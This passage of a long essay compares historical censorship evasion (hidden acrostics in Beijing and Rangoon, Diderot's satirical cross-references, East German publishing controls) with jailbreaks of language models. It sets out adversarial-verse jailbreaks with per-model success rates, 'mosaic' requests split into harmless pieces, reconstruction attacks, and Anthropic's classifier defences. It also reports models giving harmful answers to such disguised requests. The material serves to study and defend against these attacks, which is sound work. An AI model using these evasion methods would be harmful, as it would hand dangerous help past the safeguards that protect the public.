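Some of the improvement in helpfulness comes from how the researchers measured it. Their automatic scale gave a flat refusal 1 point out of 4 and a refusal with safety advice 2, so a model could gain a point without providing anything the user had asked for. The preference of the human reviewers is better evidence because the reviewers did not use that scale.

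The requests also came from ordinary ChatGPT use, not from skilled attackers who rephrase a question until something works. The results show that the method handles ambiguous requests better than refusal training does, but not how well it resists a determined jailbreaker. The model that scored safety during training read the request along with the answer, so a convincing pretext might influence its scores as it might influence a filter.

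Intent still matters under the policy. If a user announces a plan to hurt someone, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to anybody else. A stated good purpose, however, should not unlock dangerous detail. This difference seems sensible because anyone can claim either purpose, but people rarely lie to look guilty. The later *ALTSTEER* (2026) continues in this direction, keeping the refusals but steering the model towards explaining them and offering constructive alternatives.

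The libel courts made a similar change when they stopped asking what words might innocently mean and began asking what readers would take them to mean. In both cases the new rule gives less protection to people with an innocent purpose. When GPT-5 was asked the technical version of the fireworks question, it withheld the numbers, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers. A licensed professional planning a display would get the same answer as everyone else, unless OpenAI could check who was asking.

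## Verse and hidden acrostics

An acrostic hides its message in the arrangement of the words, whereas an ironic compliment appears in an ordinary sentence that a prosecutor can quote. Usually the first letters or words of the lines spell out the message, and anyone who reads the lines normally sees only a poem. Two such poems appeared in print under governments that watched the press closely, in China in 1991 and in Burma in 2008.

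### A diagonal in the People's Daily

On 20 March 1991, the overseas edition of the People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, printed a poem called "Lantern Festival" by a Chinese student in the United States. It has eight lines of seven characters each, a form that goes back to the Tang dynasty, and it expresses homesickness and a wish to serve the country. But the characters on the diagonal from the end of the first line to the start of the seventh read "Li Peng step down, pacify the people's anger."

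Li was the premier, and many people blamed him for sending the army against demonstrators in June 1989. In the eighth line, which is outside the diagonal, the poet looks forward to spring spreading across the sacred land. A news digest in the German journal *China aktuell* that begins with *Deng Xiaoping* (1991) took "spring" to mean the democracy movement.

The poet was an engineering student in Los Angeles who used the pen name Zhu Haihong. In the Los Angeles Times' *Poem With Hidden Protest Gladdens Chinese Dissidents*, he said he wrote the poem as a joke to cheer up friends who were depressed about events at home. The premier's name made the joke possible because *li* also means "plum" and *peng* is a mythical bird that can suggest a bright future. Zhu sent the poem to Beijing in the spring of 1990 and forgot about it.

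The manuscript sat in the newspaper's files for about a year before someone chose it. A spokesman called the publication an accident. *China aktuell* doubted this because some of the characters are unusual for this kind of verse or appear in unusual places, and an attentive, educated editor should have noticed. Perhaps the newspaper had few such editors left. It had dismissed or sidelined many of them after the 1989 protests, and some of their replacements were army political officers with little schooling. But the journal thought it more likely that Li had enemies on the staff.

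Zhu's own account suggests a simpler explanation, since he said he found the form difficult and had made a lot of mistakes with it. An editor who noticed the odd words could have taken them for an engineer's weak verse, just as Loseff's censors took a writer's signals for bad writing. The odd words are therefore weak evidence of what the staff knew.

The overseas edition was hard to find in China, but copies of the poem soon appeared all over Beijing. Chinese students abroad praised it on their computer network. The Ministry of State Security began an investigation, and Li called the poem "a small matter, not worth considering" at a press conference. Zhu was safely abroad and anonymous. He later heard rumours that the authorities had investigated and possibly dismissed an editor and a reporter, and he said he felt very guilty.

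Some readers kept looking for hidden messages after they had found the real one. Some thought the pen name referred to a pig that still held power, others to a churning sea of blood. According to Zhu, the name meant nothing in particular.

### A Valentine's poem in Rangoon

In January 2008, the Rangoon weekly *Love Journal* printed "February 14", an eight-line poem about heartbreak by Saw Wai, a well-known poet who lived in Burma and published under his own name. PEN America's *Two-Year Sentence for Leading Poet* shows that the opening syllables of the lines spell out *Ar-na-yu-gyi Hmu-gyi Than Shwe*, or "Power-crazed Senior General Than Shwe". Than Shwe headed the military government.

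His name also consists of ordinary words. *Than* means "million" and *shwe* means "gilded", so the poet could end by asking millions of people who know how to love to clap their gilded hands. The poem begins less naturally, by attributing the thought about heartbreak to somebody called Arensberg, presumably because the poet needed a word that starts with *Ar*.

The journal's editor said he had passed the poem innocently, according to IFEX, a network of free-expression groups. Shah Paung's *Poet Arrested After Coded Protest* (2008) describes both the publisher and the editor-in-chief as close to the military authorities, which makes the editor's claim easier to believe. The government's censors also missed the message, though they had some reason to look for it. Burmese dissidents had used similar techniques before, according to BBC News' *Burma poet held for secret insult*.

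Readers soon noticed, and the issue sold out as word spread. The authorities arrested Saw Wai on 22 January, the day after publication. The Independent could not establish whether officials had found the message themselves or an informer had told them. Saw Wai received a two-year sentence for what the Poetry Foundation's *Burmese Poet Released from Prison* (2010) calls a "crime against public tranquility". His sentence ended in January 2010, but the government held him for another four months, according to *Poet Saw Wai freed four months after completing two-year jail term*, a statement by two press freedom groups.

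### What a hidden position can do

Readers need some background knowledge to understand a nickname or an allegory, but to find an acrostic they only need to know where to look, which a friend can tell them in two or three words. The censor can use the same tip, so the writer has to hope that the censor hears it last. In both cases the censor did, after people already had copies.

An acrostic gives the writer little deniability. People can argue about whether Shvarts's dragon is Stalin, but not about which words appear on Zhu's diagonal, and chance is not a plausible excuse. If a poet picked every character at random from 2,000 common ones, a particular seven-character sentence would appear on a particular diagonal about once in 10²³ poems. Real poets don't pick at random, and a suspicious reader can try many sentences and directions, but a coincidence would still be extremely unlikely. A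 short name could more plausibly appear by chance, as the students who puzzled over Zhu's pen name discovered.

An acrostic also takes much more text than it hides, which makes it practical for a slogan or an insult but impractical for instructions. Zhu needed 56 characters to hide seven. At one hidden character per seven-character line, a technical procedure of 500 characters would take 3,500 characters of verse, all of which would have to make sense as a poem.

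Software could catch most acrostics. A grid of eight lines by seven characters can be read along only 86 straight paths, counting both directions, and a program could compare each with a blacklist in an instant. Searching for two-character names would produce false positives on a large site, but searching for whole sentences would produce hardly any. The writer could respond with a more complicated arrangement, but then fewer readers would find the message.

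A jailbreaker could hide a forbidden word the same way and tell the model where to find it. That would be a small cipher, with the same weaknesses as the ciphers Zhu and colleagues tested.

### Verse with nothing hidden

Verse also helped the two poets by leading editors to expect harmless content. The People's Daily often printed patriotic verse, and a Valentine's poem suited a magazine called *Love Journal*. Readers also forgive strange wording in a poem that would look suspicious in a news report.

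This change in how people receive a text doesn't require an acrostic, but it seldom gets a text past human censors on its own. Joseph Browne wrote his satire on a judge in verse, and the government still sent him to Newgate. If Zhu had put "Li Peng step down" in his first line, no editor who wanted to keep his job would have printed the poem, even if it scanned well.

Language models were much less consistent. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues sent harmful requests in verse to 25 models from nine companies. They wrote 20 of the poems by hand, in English and Italian, about subjects such as weapons and computer attacks. On average, 62% of the answers were harmful. The researchers sent each poem once and did not try to persuade models that refused.

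They also took 1,200 harmful requests from a standard safety test by the industry group MLCommons and had a model, DeepSeek-R1, turn them into verse. The requests succeeded 8% of the time in prose and 43% in verse. The rates varied widely among the models tested, as this selection shows.

| Model | Hand-written poems | Standard requests in prose | Standard requests in verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 10.2% | 66.7% |
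| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95% | 8.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3 Max | 90% | 2.9% | 55.4% |
| Grok 4 | 35% | 16.0% | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35% | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| All 25 models | 62% | 8.1% | 43.1% |

The title's word "universal" is too strong. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer harmful answers to the standard requests in verse than in prose, and the rates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models mostly stayed below 10%. The effect was very large for most other companies' models. Qwen3 Max gave far fewer harmful answers than Grok 4 in prose, but more in verse. Bisconti and colleagues argue that regulators who rely on fixed test questions may overestimate how safe a model is in practice, and these two models are a good example.

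Smaller models often gave fewer harmful answers to the hand-written poems than larger ones from the same company. GPT-5 nano, the smallest of its family, gave none. This may be because weaker models don't understand the figurative language well enough to work out the request, much as GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read the encoded requests in 2023. But the pattern isn't reliable, since OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, did worse than the larger gpt-oss-120b on both sets of poems. How a company trains its models seems to matter more than their size.

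### How far to trust the percentages

Three models labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, and the majority label was final. Five people then checked 600 of the roughly 60,000 answers and mostly agreed with the models. The three models were also among the 25 being tested, so each helped to judge its own answers.

Bisconti and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe if it gave detailed instructions or willingly engaged with a harmful request, even if the answer was of little use. They note that model judges tend to label too many answers as harmful, yet they describe their own figures as a probable lower bound because they judged conservatively. Their broad definition of "unsafe" makes that hard to accept. They also did not measure whether the answers were correct, so the jailbreak tax for verse is unknown. A model that has to interpret a metaphor before it can answer may well misunderstand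 part of the question.

The 62% figure also lacks a baseline, since the study gives no success rate for the same 20 requests in prose. Outsiders cannot easily supply one because the researchers withheld the poems for safety reasons and published only a harmless imitation about baking a cake. This is a sensible precaution, but other teams have to write their own poems, and if their results differ, they won't know whether the models or the poems were responsible.

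The 1,200 standard requests provide better evidence because they have a prose version for comparison. However, automatic conversion to verse can change the substance of a request as well as its style. The researchers removed the few poems whose category of harm had changed, but even when the category stays the same, the request in the poem can be more or less specific than the original.

### Looking for the cause

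Several members of the same group tried to find out why verse works. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) studied one model, Qwen3-14B, a small model whose internal workings anyone can inspect. They used nearly the same set of standard requests, and the model gave harmful answers to 10.44% of them in prose and 46.92% in verse.

They then tested one poetic device at a time, such as rhyme, metre, imagery or word order, by removing it from poems that had produced harmful answers and adding it to prose requests that the model had refused. On average, changing a device reversed about 16% of the outcomes. If one device were responsible, changing it should have reversed most of them.

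The most useful clue came from rhyme. Removing it turned 5 of 30 harmful answers into refusals, and adding it to 30 refused prose requests produced 7 harmful answers. The researchers found that those seven resulted from changes in wording, not from rhyme itself. To make the lines rhyme, they had replaced words that usually trigger a refusal with milder synonyms.

The researchers therefore tested vocabulary alone. They put the harmful terms from the prose requests back into the poems and took them out of the prose, which changed the outcomes consistently. Swapping in moderately neutral terms did not. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that no single device explains the effect and that irregularities of style add up. The first conclusion is convincing. The second is less so, because the only change that worked consistently was a change of words, which suggests that vocabulary accounts for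 more of the effect than the general strangeness of verse does. They don't report how many outcomes this changed, so vocabulary's share of the effect remains uncertain.

Indirect wording also worked without verse in Karne's study of Gemma 4. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) reached an average success rate of 71.3% with prose stories in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, so verse is not essential.

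One result in the follow-up raises doubts about the size of the effect. Before the main experiment, the researchers ran 20 pairs of requests through Qwen3-14B and labelled the answers by hand. The model gave harmful answers to 7 of the verse requests and 6 of the prose requests. Twenty pairs are too few to rule out a substantial difference, but the main experiment found a gap of more than 36 percentage points, which would probably have produced a larger difference even in this small sample. Perhaps the 20 prose requests were unusually hard to refuse. The automatic conversion to verse may also have changed the requests in other ways that added to the effect.

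### What the model notices

The same study also recorded the model's attention for the first 50 words or word fragments of each answer. Attention is the set of weights that control how much each earlier word influences the next one. Sorokoletova and colleagues averaged these weights within each combination of three stages of the answer, four groups of the model's layers and six kinds of word in the request, such as figurative or technical words. This gave 3 × 4 × 6 = 72 numbers for each request.

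Using these numbers, simple statistical classifiers correctly classified requests as verse or prose 98.5% of the time. They predicted whether the answer would be harmful much less accurately. Those predictions were right about 67% of the time for prose and 66% for verse, compared with about half the time for guessing.

The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that only counted line breaks would probably do well too. The poems were on average more than three times as long as the prose requests, and attention to punctuation, which included line breaks, was among the strongest clues. Still, the result rules out the explanation that the model doesn't distinguish verse from prose. It processes the two differently, but the difference has little to do with whether it refuses.

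Despite the second result, the model may still have an internal sign of danger. Attention is only one part of the computation, and the researchers suspect that the relevant information lies elsewhere. Anthropic's probes cover a model's internal activity more broadly, so they might detect a harmful request in verse even where attention gives little warning. The researchers did not test this on Qwen3-14B.

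### Closer to the love poem than to the acrostic

The verse jailbreak resembles the second use of form, in which verse changes how readers receive the whole text. The request is in the sentences themselves, so a model doesn't have to collect syllables from the beginnings of lines to find it. This comparison is an inference, since none of the three studies discusses acrostics or censorship.

The historical parallel is weaker than it looks. The editors in Beijing and Rangoon apparently saw nothing forbidden, while a model that gives a useful answer must have understood the request. It is more like an editor who understands a demand for the premier's resignation but prints it because it's in a poem. Wei and colleagues' concept of mismatched generalization describes this better than the history of censorship does, because the model has learned to read verse but has had too little training in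 refusing requests written in it.

The vocabulary test suggests that verse also resembles code words. A poet can call a dangerous thing by a softer name, much as a Weibo user writes "Holland" for Henan. If poems get through mainly because they lack trigger words, verse helps partly by providing a respectable reason to leave those words out. A poem can also replace the whole vocabulary of a request without looking odd, whereas a homophone replaces one word at a time.

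### Countermeasures for verse

Verse is easy to recognise, so a developer could treat it as a signal that a request needs a second look. A separate model could restate the poem in plain prose, and the filter could check the restatement. This makes more sense than blocking all requests in verse, which would also shut out people who paste in their own poems for comment and would do nothing about indirect requests in prose.

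The restatement would have to name the subject bluntly to help much. If it only removed the line breaks and kept the poem's softer words, the filter might let it through just as the model did. The model that writes the restatement must also be good at interpreting metaphor, which brings back the problem of the small filter.

Checking the answer avoids much of this difficulty, as it does with allegory, because usable instructions have to be plain. Bisconti and colleagues tested models with their default settings and did not examine extra filters that a company might add, so their success rates may overstate how often a harmful answer would reach the user of a well-protected product.

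Training on reworded requests should also help, as it did with Karne's filter, and there's no obvious reason why verse should be different. The training set would need plenty of harmless poems, including dark ones about murder and war. Otherwise the filter might learn to treat poetry in general as suspicious, as GPT-4o-mini apparently did with Chinese posts.

All the models in the three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models have improved since. FAR.AI found no reusable jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that automatically converting requests into verse does not work reliably on them. This is only indirect evidence about verse, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were already the most resistant to it in 2025. For models from other companies, where verse raised the success rate by as much as 68 percentage points, a developer should test the current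 version with verse prompts before assuming the problem is gone.

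## The Encyclopédie and forbidden claims spread over harmless articles

Zhu's and Saw Wai's poems each fitted on a single page, so an official who knew where to look had the whole message in front of him. The French *Encyclopédie* spread some of its criticism over articles hundreds of pages apart, often in different volumes. Its editors were Denis Diderot, who had spent three months in prison for his irreligious books, and the mathematician Jean d'Alembert. It came out between 1751 and 1772 in 17 volumes of text and 11 of plates, with about 74,000 articles by more than 140 contributors. Most articles, on subjects such as brass-making and surgery, were uncontroversial.

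The editors stayed orthodox in the articles a censor would check first. According to *How Diderot's Encyclopedia Challenged the King* (Curran, 2019), they usually commissioned conventional articles on subjects such as "Adam", "Baptism" and "Christ". They put doubts in obscure articles. In one on a Central Asian plant that supposedly grew a lamb on its stem, Diderot remarked that the more extraordinary a claim is, the more witnesses it needs, and that marvels only a few people have seen hardly deserve belief. Readers could apply this argument about a plant to the miracles of the Church.

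### Diderot's explanation

Diderot described the method in the article "Encyclopédie" in the fifth volume (1755). Most cross-references connect related subjects, he wrote, but some should set articles against each other. If a national prejudice commanded respect, its article should present it respectfully, with all the arguments in its favour, and then refer the reader to articles whose principles contradicted it. Readers would draw the conclusion themselves, so no article had to state it.

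Diderot also described satirical cross-references, using the article "Cordeliers", the French name for the Franciscans, as an example. The article gives a humourless history of the order, describes its clothing, especially the hood, and ends by praising the friars' sobriety, piety and morals. It then refers the reader to "Capuchon", or "Hood", where Diderot writes that the friars fought for more than a century over whether the hood should be narrow or wide, and that it took four popes to end the dispute. (Curran calls this story fabricated, though Franciscans did quarrel over the cut of their habits in the fourteenth century.) Diderot says that the comic word, and what the reader finds under it, might suggest that the praise in "Cordeliers" is ironic.

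Neither article was very dangerous alone. "Capuchon", in the second volume, made fun of an old dispute about clothes, and "Cordeliers", in the fourth, praised a religious order. The fourth volume appeared more than two years after the second, so a censor reading it had to remember "Capuchon" or have the second volume at hand to connect the two articles.

Some cross-references worked even if the reader never looked them up. The article on cannibals referred readers to "Altar", "Communion" and "Eucharist", and they could get the joke from the headings alone. The editors could still have defended the references as history, because pagans had accused the first Christians of cannibalism.

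### How much readers noticed

Diderot claimed, without giving evidence, that references between opposing articles worked quickly on good minds and quietly but infallibly on everyone else. Blanchard and Olsen, in *Mapping 18th Century Structures of Knowledge* (2000), counted about 61,700 cross-references in 22,955 articles. They compare the reader to a hiker who sees the paths leading from one spot but never the whole mountain range. Only a few references are well known for their satire. Curran discusses three cases, and *A Diderot Pictorial Encyclopedia of Trades and Industry* adds one that leads from two gods of the Vandals to "Immortality" and "Soul". A reader looking up brass might never have come across any of them, and following one often meant taking down another large volume.

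Curran argues that the chance of finding such jokes made people read the work more thoroughly than an ordinary dictionary. This is plausible, but the complaints described by the abbé Irailh in *Querelles littéraires* (1761) concern individual articles. One Franciscan published a pamphlet against the *Encyclopédie* because the work had mocked Duns Scotus, the order's great medieval theologian. The article "Capuchon" then compared quarrels over Scotus to quarrels over hoods, and the friar replied with a second pamphlet in 1754. He warned the editors not to try anything under "Cordon", the word for the Franciscans' rope belt. At least one hostile reader had therefore learned to expect mockery under harmless headings, though Irailh mentions no objection to the reference from "Cordeliers".

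Diderot had reservations too. In a passage that the Académie de Versailles' *Les renvois dans l'Encyclopédie* reproduces, he says he dislikes frequent satirical references, including the one to "Capuchon", because later readers would not know the circumstances and would find the jokes childish. He was probably right that later readers would need help understanding them, since most people who know these jokes today learned about them from a scholar.

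### Bans on the work and cuts to the articles

The authorities first acted against the work as a whole. In February 1752, after a scandal over a contributor's theology thesis, the royal council banned the two volumes that had appeared. Its reasons, as Irailh quotes them, were that the volumes contained maxims that tended to destroy royal authority and used "obscure and equivocal terms" to lay the foundations of irreligion. Because it banned both volumes entirely, the council did not have to settle what any particular article meant.

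The editors' defence, reproduced in ARTFL, the University of Chicago's online edition, dealt with particular phrases and articles. They said that readers could fairly understand the offending phrases in another way, and that the most offensive ones came from a respected, officially approved book. They also pointed out that other people had written the articles, so sharing the work among many authors had also spread the blame.

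Work resumed in 1753. Irailh thought the dictionary had only gained from the affair, though the editors became more cautious. Chrétien-Guillaume de Malesherbes, the official in charge of the book trade, sympathised with them and helped save the project. As part of the settlement, theologians read the articles before they were printed. If they judged each article separately, they had little reason to object to the praise in "Cordeliers".

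In 1759, after further scandals, the council revoked the publishers' royal privilege to print and sell the work. The revocation again applied to the articles on surgery and brass as much as to the jokes about friars. But some 4,000 subscribers had paid in advance, and Malesherbes let the editors continue unofficially. According to Diderot's daughter, Malesherbes had once offered to hide Diderot's papers in his own house when he had to order their seizure. The last ten volumes of text came out together in the winter of 1765–66, with a false Swiss address on the title page.

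The printer of these volumes, André-François Le Breton, probably cut more from them than anyone else. He also printed the official directory of the court and government, so he had a lot to lose. After Diderot approved the proofs, Le Breton secretly removed passages he thought too bold. Diderot found out in 1764, too late to restore them.

| Measure | What it acted on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
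| Ban of 1752 | The first two volumes | It stopped harmless articles too, and work resumed within about a year |
| Reading by theologians | Single articles | A reader of one article could miss what it meant beside another |
| Loss of the privilege in 1759 | The whole work | Officials let the work continue |
| Le Breton's cuts | Passages in the last ten volumes | They damaged the text and depended on one man's fears |

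Someone who cuts a single passage can break a link between two articles without knowing about the link. If Le Breton had made "Capuchon" respectable, the reference to it from "Cordeliers" would have lost its point.

The censors could also have followed the references that led readers to the criticism, especially after Diderot explained the trick in 1755. The 74,000 articles form about 2.7 billion possible pairs, too many for anyone to compare, but the editors printed only about 61,700 references. At five minutes each, ten officials could have checked them all in about three months.

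### Requests in harmless parts

Some jailbreaks divide a forbidden request into parts that a filter accepts. The comparison with the *Encyclopédie* is an inference. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the general method a "mosaic prompt". They describe a forbidden text *w* as a set of permitted pieces, *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, that a structure *S* holds together:

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ)

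The user asks for each piece in a separate conversation. The filter checks one piece at a time and correctly allows it, because many people need that piece for ordinary purposes. The user then assembles the pieces where no filter can check the result. The paper's examples are malicious programs made of ordinary software functions. The paper credits the idea to Isaac Asimov. In his fiction, robots that may not harm people could still poison someone if each carried out one innocent-looking step.

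Besides a theorem about the limits of checking meaning, Glukhov and colleagues work out an extreme case in which a filter allows only two answers. A user could let one stand for 0 and the other for 1, and extract a forbidden text bit by bit in separate conversations. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 24,000 conversations, and the model would have to cooperate in every one. This shows that no output filter can be perfect unless it makes the model useless, but it is not a practical way to get instructions.

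A more important limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that the user has to know how the pieces fit together. Each letter of the alphabet is harmless, but only someone who already knows a text can put its letters in order. Similarly, a beginner who wants to build a weapon does not know which harmless questions to ask or how to combine the answers. Mosaic prompts should therefore help a beginner less than a competent person, who can use them to save time. Glukhov and colleagues did not measure how much either would gain.

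The *Encyclopédie* printed cross-references that any reader or censor could follow from one article to another. The user of a mosaic prompt doesn't reveal how the pieces connect, which makes the method much harder to detect.

### Filters that learn from written rules

Anthropic designed its filters mainly to keep people from getting help with long technical procedures. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) focused on "universal" jailbreaks, which work on nearly all harmful questions in a field. A beginner would need reliable answers to many questions, so stopping universal jailbreaks should prevent much of the harm even if an answer occasionally gets through.

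Anthropic trained an input filter and an output filter from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. One rule allows explanations of the properties of household chemicals, for example, and another blocks help with purifying restricted ones. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers for every category. The developers then had these translated, reworded and disguised with known jailbreaks, so the filters would learn to recognise the same content in many forms. They also added harmless texts to reduce false positives. The output filter updates its score with every word or word fragment, so it can stop an answer partway through.

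Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got it to answer ten harmful questions. About 183 took an active part and spent more than 3,000 hours on it, by the researchers' estimate. A model graded each answer by how much it had in common with answers from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports reached even half of the unprotected model's level of detail on all ten questions. When the researchers required about the same level of detail, no participant got more than six answers, even with all their reports combined.

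But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it useless as a product. A later version, designed to block help with chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated test on jailbreaks absent from its training, it blocked over 95%, compared with 14% for the model alone. The 2025 study therefore reports no single system that both did well against human attackers and had a low rate of false positives.

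The most successful participants often reworded a harmful question as an innocent technical one, or got very long answers that happened to cover many of the grader's points. Sharma and colleagues believe these participants mainly exploited the grading, because many answers were less useful than their scores suggested. They may well be right, but a mosaic prompt raises the same difficulty. A grader or filter can judge whether a piece of general knowledge is harmless to most people, but not whether a particular user knows how to combine it with the other pieces.

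A beginner who is missing some of the pieces may still fail. In a simplified model of a long procedure, Sharma and colleagues assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step. For ten steps, the chance of getting all the details is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. In reality the steps are not independent, and an attacker can try again or look elsewhere, so the true chance could be much higher.

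### Reading the answer with the question

Besides disguised answers, Cunningham and colleagues describe another way around these separate filters. In "reconstruction attacks", the user scatters the pieces of a harmful question through a long harmless text and tells the model to put them back together. This resembles the *Encyclopédie* more closely than a mosaic prompt does, because the text the censor receives contains both the pieces and the instructions for joining them. The input filter may still miss the question among the harmless material.

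Anthropic's 2026 filter checks the request and the answer together while the model is still writing. Scattered pieces often become easier to recognise once the model begins to reassemble them. The filter works much like a censor who reads the articles "Cordeliers" and "Capuchon" together.

This made the filters use about 50% more computation, because a larger model had to read every answer. Anthropic made up for this by checking in two stages. A first filter that needs little computation reads everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to a better one, much as Beyondsoft's software sent heavily coloured pages to a person. The first filter does not refuse anything itself, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. In the final version, the first filter is a probe, which adds almost no computation because it reuses calculations the main model makes anyway. It sent about 5.5%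 of traffic to the second stage, which combines the scores of the probe and the better filter.

| System | Computing cost (separate filters = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, then a better one | 28 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
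| Probe first, then a better filter | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The separate filters in the table are newer than those in the 2025 paper, so their refusal rate differs from the earlier 0.38%. Reading the question and answer together also roughly halved refusals, perhaps because the question can show that an alarming-looking answer is harmless.

A serious vulnerability here means a method that got a model to answer more than five of eight harmful questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 8 in about 993,000 attempts on the three newer systems combined, less than half the rate for the separate filters. With so few, the differences among the three systems could easily be chance. The lower combined rate is fairly good evidence that the new approach helps, although Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between tests.

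Testers found four methods that got the system with separate filters to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours. On the final system, they found none in about 1,700 hours. But experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two filters in sequence, using automated tools and considerable effort. "No universal jailbreak" therefore means that these testers found none, and a more determined group might find one.

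### Conversations, accounts and other companies' models

A filter that reads a whole conversation can detect when a user asks for the parts one after another. If the user starts a new conversation for each part, the developer has to compare all requests from the same account.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations. The group divided the attacks into small technical tasks and claimed to be testing the targets' defences. The model carried out many tasks that looked routine on their own. Checks on single requests had let the campaign through, but Anthropic eventually noticed suspicious activity by monitoring accounts and closed the ones involved. By then, a few of the break-ins had succeeded.

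Deciding when harmless questions add up to a harmful one is hard. A chemistry student may ask dozens of questions in a term that look worrying together. Sharma and colleagues found more false positives on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic, and a filter that tracked months of questions could easily make this worse. Keeping and searching such records would also somewhat reduce users' privacy.

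Someone can avoid this kind of monitoring by sending the parts from different accounts. The developer may be able to connect the accounts through payment details or network addresses, but a careful user will try to keep these separate too. If the parts go to different companies' models, no company sees the whole request unless they share their records. If one part goes to an open-weight model on the user's own computer, there may be no record to share. Glukhov and colleagues consider it impossible to track requests divided this way. No one knows how often this happens, because a company cannot count requests it never recognises as parts of a whole.

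One of their suggestions is access control, already used in computer security, which gives trusted users more freedom and limits what others can reach. A developer can also focus on the essential parts of a divided request, since the user needs all of them and withholding one can be enough. Ordinary software functions are a poor choice to withhold because everybody needs them and they are easy to find elsewhere. Some weapons, however, require a step that few people need for any other purpose, such as purifying a restricted chemical. A filter can block help with that step without knowing the user's other requests or where they were sent.

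## Control of authors, speed and reach in East Germany and on Chinese platforms

A filter that withholds one essential step still has to recognise that step however the user words it. Some censors have relied more on controlling who could publish, how many copies a printer could make or how long a post stayed online, which they could do without decoding every text.

In June 1990 the historian Robert Darnton visited the East Berlin office that had authorised East Germany's books until late 1989. Two of its officials, Christina Horn and Hans-Jürgen Wesener, still came to work, though they had nothing left to censor. Darnton described their methods in *The New York Review of Books* and later in his book *Censors at Work* (2014).

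### A year's fiction in one plan

East Germany's constitution forbade censorship, and officials called their censorship "appraisal" and "approval", according to the Deutsche Nationalbibliothek's *Imprimatur*. But no printer would accept a manuscript without an authorisation slip from the censorship office, and the Communist Party or the state owned every printing plant.

Publishers submitted a proposal for each book about two years before it was due to appear. An official summarized each proposal on an index card. A committee of writers, publishers, booksellers, librarians and academics discussed the year's proposals, and the office combined them into a plan. The plan for 1990 took 78 pages to list every work of fiction that East Germany was to publish that year.

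The plan then went to the party's Central Committee, which gave its decisions orally and without reasons. It might postpone one author for a year and limit another to an edition of 10,000 copies. Horn's section read the finished text line by line only after the party had ruled on the author, the subject and the number of copies.

Horn and Wesener also used tricks to get books past their own superiors. They hid difficult books among harmless ones in the plan and described them neutrally, avoiding words such as "critical" and "ecological". They left about forty places empty so they could add risky titles later and take them to Central Committee members individually, because members meeting as a group tried to outdo one another in strictness. The party's ideologists knew about these tricks but could not easily find the suspect entries among hundreds of summaries. Diderot's censors had a similar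 problem.

When criticism got past censors, the main reason was seldom that they couldn't read between the lines. In an extract from *Censors at Work* in The Dish's *The Censor As Literary Critic* (2014), Darnton says that East Germany's censors included authors, scholars and critics. The censors wanted deniability too, so Wesener authorised Christoph Hein's novel *Der Tangospieler*, which shows how Stalinism damaged private lives, without telling the head of the office, who could then plead ignorance. Wesener had reason to present himself as a friend of literature in 1990, but his account is still better evidence that some officials understood a text and kept quiet than the Soviet anecdotes are.

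### Careers and self-censorship

Horn and Wesener told Darnton that writers did most of the censoring in their own heads and that publishers' editors did most of the rest. Their office approved 200 to 250 manuscripts of new East German fiction a year and rejected about six.

So few rejections could mean that the officials were lenient or that writers had learned what not to submit. *Literary Creativity and Censorship* (Hohoff, 2015) gives good reasons to believe the second. To be published, authors had to join the official writers' association, whose members promised to acknowledge the party's leading role in culture. Writers who conformed could expect grants, prizes, large print runs and reading tours.

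They also depended on the party for much in their private lives. The office of Kurt Hager, the party's chief ideologist, kept lists of writers who asked for visas, cars, better housing or help getting their children into university, as Timothy Garton Ash notes in his review of Darnton's book for The New York Review of Books. The party could refuse any of these requests without showing what a sentence in their work meant.

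Erich Loest's novel *Es geht seinen Gang* (1977) includes a scene in which police violently break up a crowd of Beatles fans. After four hours of argument with his publisher, Loest kept the scene but gave up his remarks about the abuse of power. His editor had refused to submit the book if Loest insisted on one particular sentence, so Loest crossed it out. Censors usually demanded that authors agree to such cuts, so Hohoff finds it hard to say where state censorship ended and self-censorship began.

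East Germany's censors still missed things. In 1981 a state-approved anthology printed a poem by Uwe Kolbe that looks like a list of verbs. The first letters of the words form a message to the "dotards in power", wishing that the daily revolution would tear them to pieces. When the authorities noticed, they barred Kolbe from appearing in public for four years, which gave other poets a reason not to try the same thing.

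The state worried less about small audiences. Very small print runs did not need a permit, and from 1982 writers systematically used this exemption to circulate poems and artists' books. The office allocated the paper for everything else, so it could keep a difficult book scarce even after authorising it.

### Posts that could draw a crowd

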